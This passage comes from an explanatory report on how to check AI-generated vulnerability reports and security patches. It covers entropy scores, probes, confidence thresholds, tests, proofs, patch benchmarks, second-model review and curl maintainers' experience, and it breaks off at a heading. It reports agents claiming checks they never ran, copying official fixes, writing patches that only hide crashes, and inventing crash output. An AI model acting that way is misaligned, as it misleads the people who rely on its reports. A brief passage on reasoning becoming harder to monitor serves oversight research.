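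1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. In the standard method, a small language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and puts them in the same group only if both do.
3. Compute the entropy H from the share p of answers in each group.

```
H = −Σ p ln p
```

Some versions, such as the one *CoE* (2026) describes, weight each answer by its token probability instead of counting all answers equally.

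Suppose ten reviews of the Flask function produce seven reports of SQL injection, two verdicts of "safe" and one report of a different flaw:

```
H = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1)
  = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230
  ≈ 0.80
```

With ten answers, the score reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. A score of 0.80 is a reason to doubt the majority verdict, which is wrong here because the function is safe.

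Now suppose all ten reviews report SQL injection. They form one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. The model has made the same error ten times, and the semantic entropy is the same as if it had given the same correct answer ten times.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy works best on guesses. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, the entropy was ln 3, or about 1.10, the maximum for three answers. It works badly on errors the model has learned. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five answers per question. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was 0.58, barely better than chance. A model that matches the Flask function to a familiar pattern is more like one repeating a misconception than one guessing a date.

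*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) extends this objection to most such methods. It argues that they group a model's answers and measure how consistent they are, not whether they are true. That is an accurate description of what the methods compute, but agreement can still be evidence that an answer is true. If a model's errors on a task are mostly guesses, answers with higher agreement will be correct more often. A company can check this by comparing the scores with the known answers in its own trial.

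*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on four models and found that three of the methods, including semantic entropy, gave right answers worse scores than wrong ones. The models were small, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to leading models.

### Right answers that differ, and different answers that look alike

Semantic entropy can also be too high. If a model says an event happened "in 1926" six times and "in the 1920s" four times, the answers are compatible but not equivalent, so they form two groups with an entropy of 0.67. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) avoids this by adding the share of a general answer to every more specific answer that implies it. "In the 1920s" then counts as support for "in 1926", and the entropy falls to 0.

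Dong and colleagues' method raises the score when specific answers contradict each other. For three answers of "1926", three of "1929" and four of "in the 1920s", their score is 1.39, compared with 1.09 for ordinary semantic entropy.

Their method improved the AUROC by up to 7.1% over semantic entropy, with the largest gains on questions whose answers were related in this way. It also raised, by up to 3.5%, a measure of accuracy after the least certain answers are dropped. But it could make some errors harder to see. If the event actually happened in 1929, the six wrong answers of "1926" would look completely certain, because the method would count the four vaguer answers as support for that date.

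The grouping step causes other errors. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, for example replacing Paris with Madrid. A general-purpose program for comparing sentences still gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. A method that relies on such a program can put contradictory answers in one group and report too little uncertainty. The language-inference models that semantic entropy normally uses gave a similarity of only 0.29 to pairs with the same meaning, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital, and would often put them in separate groups.

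Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that compares two answers only on the fact the question asks for. It raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and question set, and it improved 120 of 126 results across seven scoring methods. It also compared answers about 30 times faster. But the gains come from better grouping, so the replacement can't help when the model repeats the same wrong answer every time and all its answers form one group.

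### Letting the model choose among its own answers

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, sampled several answers from a model, grouped them by meaning and turned the groups into a multiple-choice question, with "None of the above" as an extra option. The model then answered that question, and the probability it gave to its original answer was its confidence score.

On short factual questions, this method raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-32B from 0.890 to 0.940 compared with asking the model about a single answer, and on a harder set of questions from 0.785 to 0.850. Two extra samples were often enough, whereas some other methods needed up to 16. If all the samples agree, the model chooses between that answer and "None of the above", so it can still reject an answer it has given every time. Cao and colleagues didn't report how often it did so when the repeated answer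 was wrong. The method needs token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

### Reading the activations

Probes of a model's activations are more promising for catching errors that the model repeats. *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on the same misconceptions where semantic entropy scored 0.58. Activations can therefore contain information about whether an answer is correct even when the model would give the same wrong answer again.

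However, a probe can learn to detect something other than errors. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) examined signals from attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. Some of the signals' apparent success came from the length of the answers, and controlling for length lowered the AUROC by up to 0.28. The direction of the signal also changed between two sets of questions. Hallucinations were associated with overly concentrated attention in one set and overly diffuse attention in the other. A company would need labelled examples of its own task to know how to interpret such a signal.

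Some probes predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. They avoid repeated sampling, which *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* estimates takes five to ten times as much compute as a single answer. But they are trained on entropy scores in which a repeated error already counts as certain.

Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of doubt is becoming less useful, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

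### Comparing long analyses and code

Most of these studies used questions that can be answered in a few words. A vulnerability report contains many claims, about which line is flawed, the type of flaw, the input that triggers it and what an attacker would gain. Two reports can identify the same line but differ on whether an attacker can reach it. Grouping them as the same answer hides the most important disagreement, but treating every difference in detail as a new meaning makes all reports look uncertain.

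One score for a whole report can also hide a single false claim. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) reports that while he was writing his own paper, Claude Fable 5 gave him accurate tables of results and three false claims about how the study worked, all in the same tone. He noticed only because the claims didn't fit together.

Comparing claims one by one is a partial solution. In Cherif's version of self-consistency, software breaks each of five answers into separate claims. For each pair of answers, it then divides the number of shared claims by the number of distinct claims across both. Suppose two reports both name SQL injection and line 12, but one says any visitor can exploit the flaw and the other says an attacker must log in first. They share two of four claims, so their agreement is 0.5. The method performed only moderately in his tests, with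 an AUROC of 0.638, and he didn't test it on code analysis. For vulnerability reports, having the model fill in fixed fields, such as the line and the attacker's access, and measuring agreement separately for each would probably help.

Code causes a different problem because the language-inference models that group ordinary sentences can hardly tell programs apart. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that they often put all the programs a model had written for a task into one group. The entropy was then 0 whether or not the programs worked, and the scores were close to chance.

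Researchers instead group programs by what they do. They run all of them on the same inputs and put those with identical results in one group. Nobody needs to know the right results, so this is still a measure of agreement and not a test of correctness. Here are three ways a model might write the database query from the Flask example, assuming that the database contains users named alice and O'Brien:

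| Visitor types | Uses a placeholder | Doubles every quotation mark | Joins the text directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| `alice` | One user | One user | One user |
| `O'Brien` | One user | One user | Error |
| `' OR '1'='1` | No users | No users | Every user |

The first two versions look different but belong in one group, and the unsafe one belongs in its own. If `alice` were the only input, all three would be in the same group. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) explains that no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so any set of inputs can only approximate the correct grouping.

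*Functional Entropy* reports better detection of wrong programs with this kind of grouping, although the gains for Java were moderate. Other researchers have refined the method. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also measures how far apart the groups' results are, and *Code-MUE* (2026) links programs whose behaviour is similar but not identical. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) uses symbolic execution, which works out a program's behaviour for whole classes of inputs at once. All of these methods apply to code that a model writes, such as a proposed fix. A report that existing code is unsafe can't be run in the same way unless the model also supplies an attack.

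### Choosing what to review and when to abstain

Even a badly calibrated score can help an engineer decide what to read first. A system can also use it to withhold every answer that scores below a threshold. How useful the threshold is depends on how many errors it removes and how many answers it leaves.

Sánchez's data allow this calculation for two leading models. He asked AI agents each of 41 questions about financial documents three times, and had them give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. In the harder version, the relevant documents were in a folder with many irrelevant ones. The table shows what would have happened at four confidence thresholds.

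| Lowest confidence accepted | Fable 5: answers kept | Fable 5: kept answers that are wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers kept | GPT-5.6 Sol: kept answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 19.5% | 100% | 21.1% |
| 60 | 94.9% | 16.1% | 100% | 21.1% |
| 80 | 90.7% | 16.8% | 98.4% | 19.8% |
| 90 | 68.6% | 11.1% | 95.9% | 18.6% |

With a confidence threshold of 90, Fable 5 would have withheld almost a third of its answers and made errors in 11% of the rest. An engineer who reviewed only the withheld answers would have found 14 of its 23 errors, about twice as many as in a random sample of the same size. The threshold would have made little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90. An engineer who reviewed the other five would have found 4 of its 26 errors.

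These error rates are probably too high, because Sánchez's grading program rejected some correct answers over their format, such as a date written in a different style. Across the six models he tested, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%. The table leaves out four wrong answers for which Fable 5 gave no confidence score.

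Confidence scores are useful for allocating more than an engineer's time. Xie and colleagues had a model look up documents only when its confidence in answering a trivia question was low. It made 58% as many searches as it would have by always looking things up, and got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy. A company could have a cheap model read every function once, and give only the doubtful ones to an agent that can open other files. Verdicts of "safe" need scores too, because some of the doubtful ones will be for functions with flaws the model missed.

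Answers with a confidence of at least 90 were right 89% of the time for Fable 5 and 81% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best threshold differs between models. This means Kalai's rule of answering only when the chance of being right exceeds t doesn't work with raw confidence scores. A company can correct the scores by recording what share of answers is right in each confidence band. The corrected scores are closer to the real chance of being right, but they don't separate right answers from wrong ones any better if the answers stay in the same order.

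To set a threshold, the company can sort the answers from its own trial by confidence, calculate the error rate above each possible cut-off, and choose the lowest cut-off with an acceptable rate. It should then confirm the rate on the cases it reserved for the final test. Fable 5 got nine of 81 answers wrong when its confidence was above 90, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 6% to 20%. The actual range is wider because each question appeared three times.

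Raising the threshold further may not remove the remaining errors. If Fable 5's confidence within the top band was as uninformative as GPT-5.6 Sol's was overall, then its average confidence in those nine wrong answers was close to its average confidence in its right ones.

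## Checking answers by execution, proof and a second reviewer

A confidence score can't catch an error that a model makes as confidently as it gives its right answers. Someone has to check the answer another way, ideally with an oracle, which is a check outside the model that settles whether an output is right. To check the report of SQL injection in the Flask function, an engineer could start a copy of the website, type the attack into the form and see whether the database returns every user. Many claims have no check this decisive, and passing a check often shows less than people assume.

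### From a crash to a proof

The simplest way to check a reported flaw is to see whether it crashes the software. The model supplies an input, and a separate program feeds it to the software. A crash shows that the software mishandles that input. It doesn't show that the crash comes from the reported flaw, which was the problem Ding and Wu found in CyberGym, or that an attacker could do anything worse than stop the program. Many flaws also cause no crash. For example, an injected SQL command runs normally.

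Memory errors can also go unnoticed. A program that writes one byte past the end of a block of memory may keep running for hours with slightly damaged data. With a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, the compiler adds checks that stop the program at the first forbidden access. The detector reports the type of error and the line, which an engineer can compare with the model's claim. But it detects only memory errors in code that the input reaches, and an attacker may be unable to exploit the error it finds.

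A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it can catch wrong results as well as crashes. For the Flask function, a test could enter `O'Brien` and check that the function returns one user. This test would fail if the function joined the text directly to the query. But a project's existing tests rarely cover a flaw that nobody knew about when programmers wrote them.

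A demonstration carries out the attack on a running copy of the system and measures the effect. The copy must be isolated because a successful attack could damage real data. *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities*, from XBOW, which sells automated security testing, lists effects that ordinary software can check, such as a request from the server to an outside machine or access to data that should be out of reach. In one example, an AI agent suspected SQL injection in Z-Push, an open-source server for synchronising email, because of unusual behaviour at login. Software outside the model then sent timed requests, compared them with harmless ones, and reported the flaw only when the timing was consistent.

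A tester who can't see what the database returns can check for SQL injection by timing the page. The tester enters text containing a command that makes the database wait five seconds. If the page takes five seconds longer every time, and similar harmless text causes no delay, the database almost certainly ran the command.

An agent that can send requests and read the responses can observe the real system, so XBOW goes too far in arguing that a model can't confirm a flaw because it lacks that access. It still makes sense to have separate software do the measurement, because agents sometimes report checks they never ran. A demonstration on a copy also doesn't show whether the live system has the same settings. The live system might require a login first, for example.

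Of these tools, only a proof checker can cover every input at once. Lean, one of the best known, is a programming language in which people state theorems and write proofs. A small core program checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. Here is a theorem about the query in the Flask function:

```
def command (name : String) : String :=
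  "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"

theorem input_cannot_change_command (a b : String) :
    command a = command b := rfl
```

The definition gives the command that the function sends for a visitor's text. The theorem is that any two texts, a and b, produce the same command, and `rfl` proves it because both sides are equal by definition. The proof is correct, but it is about `command`, a one-line description somebody wrote, not the website itself. Even if the website joined the visitor's text to the query, Lean would still accept the proof.

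A model that has to supply a checked proof can still make a plausible error in the theorem's statement. It might add an assumption that is never true, which makes the theorem correct but useless. Or it might use a definition with an unexpected meaning. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which exposes steps left unproved, but a person has to read the statement to check that it means what they intended.

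### Why no single run confirms that code is safe

One working demonstration is enough to prove a reported flaw, because a flaw needs only one harmful input. Confirming a verdict of "safe" by testing would require trying every possible input, since any of them could be harmful. A form field that accepts 20 printable characters has 95²⁰ possible values, or about 3.6 × 10³⁹. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 10²³ years.

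Random testing can miss a flaw that an attacker could exploit. By the rule of three, 3,000 random inputs without a failure suggest that fewer than 0.1% of inputs cause one, but an attacker chooses the input and needs only one that works. Fuzzers, which generate test inputs automatically, search more effectively by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the program. They are good at finding flaws, but they can't prove that a program has none.

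A failed attempt to demonstrate a flaw is some evidence that the report is false. Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 reports are correct, and that an agent can build a working attack for 70% of the real flaws. It will confirm 35 reports. The other 65 include 15 real flaws, so an unconfirmed report has a 23% chance of being right. If the agent could build attacks for 95% of real flaws, that chance would be about 5%. A company that discards unconfirmed reports needs to know the agent's success rate on real flaws, which probably varies with the type of flaw.

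An engineer who judges the Flask function safe relies on the argument that, whatever a visitor types, the placeholder keeps that text out of the command. Tests can support this argument by showing that the function uses the placeholder.

### Fixes that pass the check and leave the flaw

A security fix also has to work for all inputs. It should block the reported attack and every other attack on the same weakness, while ordinary users notice no difference. Rerunning the reported attack checks only whether the fix blocks that attack.

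Meta (2025) divides the repair of a crash found by a fuzzer into four steps: analysing the crash, finding its root cause, changing the code and verifying the fix. An early Google system based on language models repaired 15% of such crashes in Google's own data set. Success rates are now much higher, but they depend heavily on verifying the fix.

*PatchBench* (2026) shows how high pass rates can be under a weak check. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, an older benchmark that supplies one crashing input for each flaw. The paper doubts that result because the model may have memorised the public fixes, and because a patch can suppress one crash without repairing the flaw. *PatchBench* countered memorisation and checked fixes more thoroughly, and the best agent then solved 59% of its 213 tasks, Wheeler reports in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a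 guide from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF.

Researchers at Northwestern University measured the effect of the check more directly in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), by applying two checks to the same patches. They collected 112 security bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests each project's developers added with the real fix. Patches from the newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time, according to Pogorelec's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). About a third of the patches that stopped the crash therefore failed the stricter check.

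For one bug in the programming language PHP, the developers corrected the faulty logic. Another patch returned an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both patches passed PHP's existing tests, but only the developers' patch passed the new test. The researchers call a patch that hides a flaw without removing it "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people will think the problem is solved.

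The developers' tests can also reject a good fix. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because the agent had also written a test that clashed with the developers' test file. A project may also accept more than one reasonable repair, and a test written for one could fail another.

Some agents passed by finding the answer. One Claude Code agent with web search downloaded the official fix within its first four tool calls. Another found an earlier related fix in the project's history and copied it almost line for line, as a human developer might reasonably do. A third read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch. An oracle can't distinguish these successes from original repairs.

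The paper also warns that developers increasingly train agents on attempts that passed a benchmark. If some of those attempts only suppressed the crash, training could teach the agent to do that again.

### The dispute over AI-written fixes

The best-known figure on AI-written fixes comes from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a password manager company. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in software including the Linux kernel and Chrome. They chose flaws whose official fixes had to change several files, functions or code paths. All six flaws became public between March and May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training.

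The researchers wrote nine prompts for each flaw, some of them with wrong information about its cause or repair. They combined these with three ways of working: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a checking tool, and free exploration. With 20 repetitions, each model produced 9 × 3 × 20 = 540 patches per flaw, and the two models produced 6,480 in total. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to look for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

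| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other significant changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were fragile because they blocked access to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the flaw let an attacker's text reach a program that evaluates expressions. Both models often responded by making certain characters in the text harmless, but replacing the evaluator with a restricted one would be a sounder fix. Programmers have the same choice in SQL, where they can try to make quotation marks harmless or use a placeholder.

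The security company Trail of Bits replied that the benchmark was misleading. According to Wheeler's summary, some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. After excluding cases where the agent seemed to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

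Of the patches, 86% stopped one known attack, while 26% closed every known route to the flaw and left the rest of the program working as before. A patch that makes the characters in the supplied attack harmless but misses another route counts only towards the 86%. Trail of Bits says that blocking an exploit is not a full repair.

1Password graded 46.1% of patches as fixing the flaw, whether or not they changed other behaviour. If the patches Trail of Bits counted were similar to the whole set, roughly 40% of patches stopped the supplied attack but left another route open or created a new flaw. This estimate is rough because the two counts cover different numbers of patches.

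Wrong instructions explain only part of the low success rate. Only 15% of patches were complete fixes with no unwanted changes when the guidance was incorrect, and 31% were when it had been carefully checked. The overall rate of 26% depends on how many prompts of each kind the researchers included, so it isn't the success rate for any one kind of prompt.

The objection about testing is more serious, because an agent that can't run the code can't discover that its fix fails. In the Northwestern experiments, telling the agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points. 1Password says its restrictions were plausible working conditions, but acknowledges feedback that they may have limited what the agents could do.

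The two figures also rest on different evidence. A program can test whether a supplied exploit still works. To reach the broader verdict, Mierczuk and colleagues had both models grade every patch, including their own, then averaged the grades and referred disagreements to people. The 26% figure is therefore less certain, although it measures a more important property.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a programme to repair open-source software, which it describes in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), and the 1Password paper criticises two of the programme's patches. Hussain (2026), also a former Trail of Bits employee, notes in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that all the paper's authors had most recently worked there. Hussain also found arithmetic errors in the paper and says it overlooks relevant earlier work, including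 Meta's benchmark for AI-written fixes.

Another critique, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, objects that the paper never measured how often people write a correct fix. In the two projects where the paper allows a comparison, the first human fix was also defective. Two cases are too few to estimate a human success rate, and without that rate we can't conclude from the 26% that models are worse at this work than people.

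The figure also does not apply to simple repairs. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 repaired 42, 44 and 43 of 56 flaws in code snippets, or 75–79%, according to manual review and a new scan. The 1Password study is best read as a warning about complex flaws. The Northwestern results support its main point, that stopping the known attack is weak evidence of a complete repair.

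### When two models make the same mistake

When a company has no definitive way to check a model's answers, it can ask a second model to check them. This helps less the more often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives a wrong yes-or-no verdict on 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the second model is wrong on 60% of the cases the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%.

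| | Independent errors | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 64% | 72% |
| The models disagree | 32% | 16% |
| Both models wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong verdicts among those where they agree | 5.9% | 14.3% |

If the models' errors are independent, an answer they agree on has about a 6% chance of being wrong, down from 20% for one model alone. If 60% of their errors overlap, the chance only falls to about 14%. The models also agree more often when their errors overlap, so they look more reliable to anyone who doesn't know the right answers.

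The alarm-filtering experiment by Wagner and colleagues gives an idea of real overlap. Of 128 false alarms, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B each failed to remove 48, and Phi-4 failed to remove 52. If their failures had been independent, all three would have missed the same alarm about seven times:

```
128 × (48/128) × (48/128) × (52/128) ≈ 7
```

All three models missed the same 26 false alarms. Each of the other two models therefore missed at least 54% of those GPT-4o missed, although their overall miss rates were 38% and 41%. The models were tuned to avoid discarding real flaws, and some false alarms were probably harder for all of them, so the overlap could differ in another setting.

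Newer agents also share failures. Wheeler reports in *PatchBench* that every agent failed the same 67 of the 213 tasks. The best agent failed about 87, so roughly three quarters of its failures were shared by all the others. Passing its failed tasks to every other agent would have solved about 20 more at most. These are failures to write a correct fix, not approvals of a wrong one, but both kinds of error may well occur on the same difficult tasks.

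Two models can produce the same wrong argument. If a second model had repeated the negative-length argument in Fort's test of the repaired FreeBSD function, it would have seemed to confirm the first model's report.

A second check is more useful if it is likely to fail for different reasons than the first. A model from another developer may help, but the results above show that it can still share many errors. It is probably better to give the second model a different job, such as writing an input that would prove the first one wrong, and have ordinary software run that input. The second model shouldn't see the first one's verdict, because an earlier verdict in the prompt can change its answer.

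### Judges misled by names and padding

A model judging code can be influenced by how the code looks, even if it never sees another verdict. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. They removed the original comments and asked models whether each program did what the problem required. They then changed the programs in ways that didn't affect how they ran, such as renaming variables to 24 random letters or adding an unused function.

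The table shows the errors of two judges on the Python programs.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o: wrong programs accepted | GPT-4o: correct programs rejected | Gemini 2.0 Flash: wrong programs accepted | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| Comment "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% | 48.2% | 11.9% |
| Random variable names | 44.6% | 12.7% | 48.2% | 15.7% |
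| Unused function | 32.8% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| Comments describing a different task | 17.5% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 31.2% |

Long, meaningless variable names made both judges, Gemini and GPT-4o, more willing to accept a program. Even slightly longer names had this effect, and it grew with their length. Padding made Gemini more lenient and GPT-4o stricter. The largest drop in accuracy was in Java, where misleading comments lowered the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted by 26.7 percentage points.

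Most of these changes raised one error rate and lowered the other, much as a leading request does. Even without the changes, both judges accepted more than a third of the wrong programs. Asking judges to write test cases before giving a verdict didn't remove the biases. The models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. For programs like these, a company can avoid the problem by running tests. Where it has to rely on a judge, it can first delete comments and unused functions and give the variables plain, consistent names.

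### Agents that dismiss real alarms

An agent that can open files and run commands has more evidence than a judge that only reads code, but it can still dismiss a real flaw. Xiong and Zhang's *Sifting the Noise*, which found that tools helped agents remove false alarms, also measured how often agents dismissed real vulnerabilities. The worst combination of agent and model dismissed 22.25% of them, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Agent False Negative*.

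Agents dismissed a much larger share of the real alarms for some types of flaw. They dismissed 77% of those about weak encryption and half of those about cookies without the Secure setting, which makes a browser send a cookie only over an encrypted connection. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, the best combination overall, dismissed 84.5% of the real alarms about weak hashing, which scrambles data such as passwords in a way that attackers can now defeat.

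The agents often gave reasons that sounded sensible. In the cookie cases, they correctly noticed that the setting was missing, but called the alarm false because an attacker didn't control the cookie's value in the test program. In some encryption cases, they found an unrelated leak of error messages and concluded that it was the only problem. They also stopped investigating when they saw code that cleans up user input, without checking whether it protects against the reported attack. Code that makes text safe to display on a web page, for instance, may not protect a database query.

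Weak encryption and missing cookie settings are also hard to demonstrate, because the program runs normally and the harm may depend on someone intercepting data later. Requiring a working attack for every flaw would wrongly dismiss many of them. Promptfoo recommends that agents never close alarms automatically and that companies exclude encryption and similar categories from agents' work. A ban on automatic closing loses much of the time saved on false alarms, so a company with good trial results might reasonably adopt only the exclusions.

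### Where expert time is best spent

An expert often knows facts that no automatic check contains, such as what a function is supposed to do, which inputs a stranger can send and which old behaviour customers rely on. The PHP developers could reject the patch that broke valid calls because they knew those calls had to work. Once they had written a test for those calls, a computer could run it on any number of patches.

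Writing such a test before reading the patches is therefore a good use of an expert's time. An attempted fix in the 1Password study cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including automated validation. If 26% of patches are good and nothing filters out the bad ones, an expert has to read almost four on average to find an acceptable one. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written the fix. An expert with a test still has to understand the flaw, but can avoid reading patches that fail.

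Some patches pass every automatic check and are still wrong. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* calls these "semantically incorrect". The team identified them by hand, which took so much effort that it ran each agent configuration only once. Commenting on 1Password's results, Anthropic likewise recommends checking patches by running them and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now.

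Experts can also concentrate on cases where two models disagree. Suppose both models review 1,000 functions with the error rates in the table above. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 320 functions, and an expert who settles all of these leaves 40 errors that both models made. With 60% overlap, the expert has only 160 disagreements to settle, but 120 shared errors remain.

The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the functions on which the models agree. In a sample of 60, they would find about nine errors on average if the overlap is 60%, and three or four if the errors are independent. If they find nine, the company should add a different kind of check, because a third model may repeat the same mistakes.

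## What open-source maintainers receive, and how they sort it

Anyone can run a model on an open-source project's public code and send the results to its maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers therefore have less choice than a company does about how many of a model's reports to read. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and many senders can't answer follow-up questions about the flaws they report.

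The best record of this change comes from curl, a program and software library for transferring data over the internet. It has many billions of installations, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures throughout the change.

### From invented crashes to real bugs

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that curl was receiving three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Several usually worked on the same report, and assessing it took anywhere from hours to days. Most reports didn't describe a real security problem.

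Some reports described bugs that don't exist. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examined one that attributed a crash to a function curl doesn't have. The crash doesn't happen, and the report supported it with fictional output from gdb, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs, including the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the crash.

curl used to pay a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities. Senders lost nothing when a report was wrong, so the bounty rewarded guessing, much as most benchmarks do. The share of accurate reports fell from one in six to one in 20 to 30 at the lowest point, according to a summary of The New Stack's *cURL's Daniel Stenberg*. Stenberg ended the payments at the end of January 2026, and curl left HackerOne, the website where it had received reports. According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, the project also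 threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. Even then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

In March curl went back to HackerOne because receiving reports through GitHub, which hosts its code, had not worked well enough. The reports were now much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that invented reports were no longer a problem. About 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as many as in 2024. The share describing real bugs that were not vulnerabilities had grown much larger. In his October talk he said the share of invented reports had stayed low.

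Ending the bounty probably wasn't the main cause of the improvement, though it may have helped. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js backed up Stenberg's account from experience in their own projects, according to etn.se's *New problem*. Better models would explain an improvement in all of these projects.

Meanwhile, the number of reports kept growing. The May figure below comes from a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*, and the October figure comes from Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October 2026.

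| Period | Security reports to curl |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days |

The team has to turn down more wrong reports than it did in September 2025, even though a higher share are correct. In September 2025 it received at most three or four reports a week. It now receives one a day and confirms 15% of them, which leaves about six a week to turn down.

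### Correct facts and a wrong conclusion

The typical error has also changed. In his slides, Stenberg describes the newer reports as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security". A typical wrong report now describes the code's behaviour correctly, but that behaviour does not put anyone at risk.

Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes two common forms. In one, a model finds a strange sequence of calls or combination of options that makes curl do something unexpected but that no real application is likely to use. In the other, the unexpected result occurs every time, so a programmer who wrote such code would notice it immediately.

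A maintainer can refute a report about a non-existent function by searching the source code for its name. A report to curl is harder to judge if it includes a short program that sets two unusual options, reuses a connection and crashes when the maintainer runs it. The crash confirms the bug, but the maintainer still has to work out whether it is a vulnerability. That depends on whether any application makes those calls in that order, whether an attacker could cause it to, and whether curl's documentation ever promised that the combination would work. The answers depend on how other people use curl, much of which can't be learned from curl's code. Even if the bug isn't a vulnerability, it may need fixing, so the maintainer can't simply close the report.

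Stenberg finds that higher-quality reports take more time, from hours to days each, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would take 20 hours of work. Some of that work is repeated because several people run the same tools and report the same flaw.

Severity is easier to judge roughly than exactly. Over the last few years, the curl team could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below HIGH, the second most serious of its four levels. Deciding whether a minor problem is a vulnerability takes longer. The team considered dismissing everything at the lowest level, but the CVE programme has an appeals process, and someone else will register a real vulnerability if curl refuses to.

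Ignoring all the reports would be dangerous because some describe serious flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced a flaw that the project had rated HIGH, only the third with that rating since 2021. The team released the next version a few weeks early to fix it. That release, on 14 October, fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for curl.

### Sorting in public

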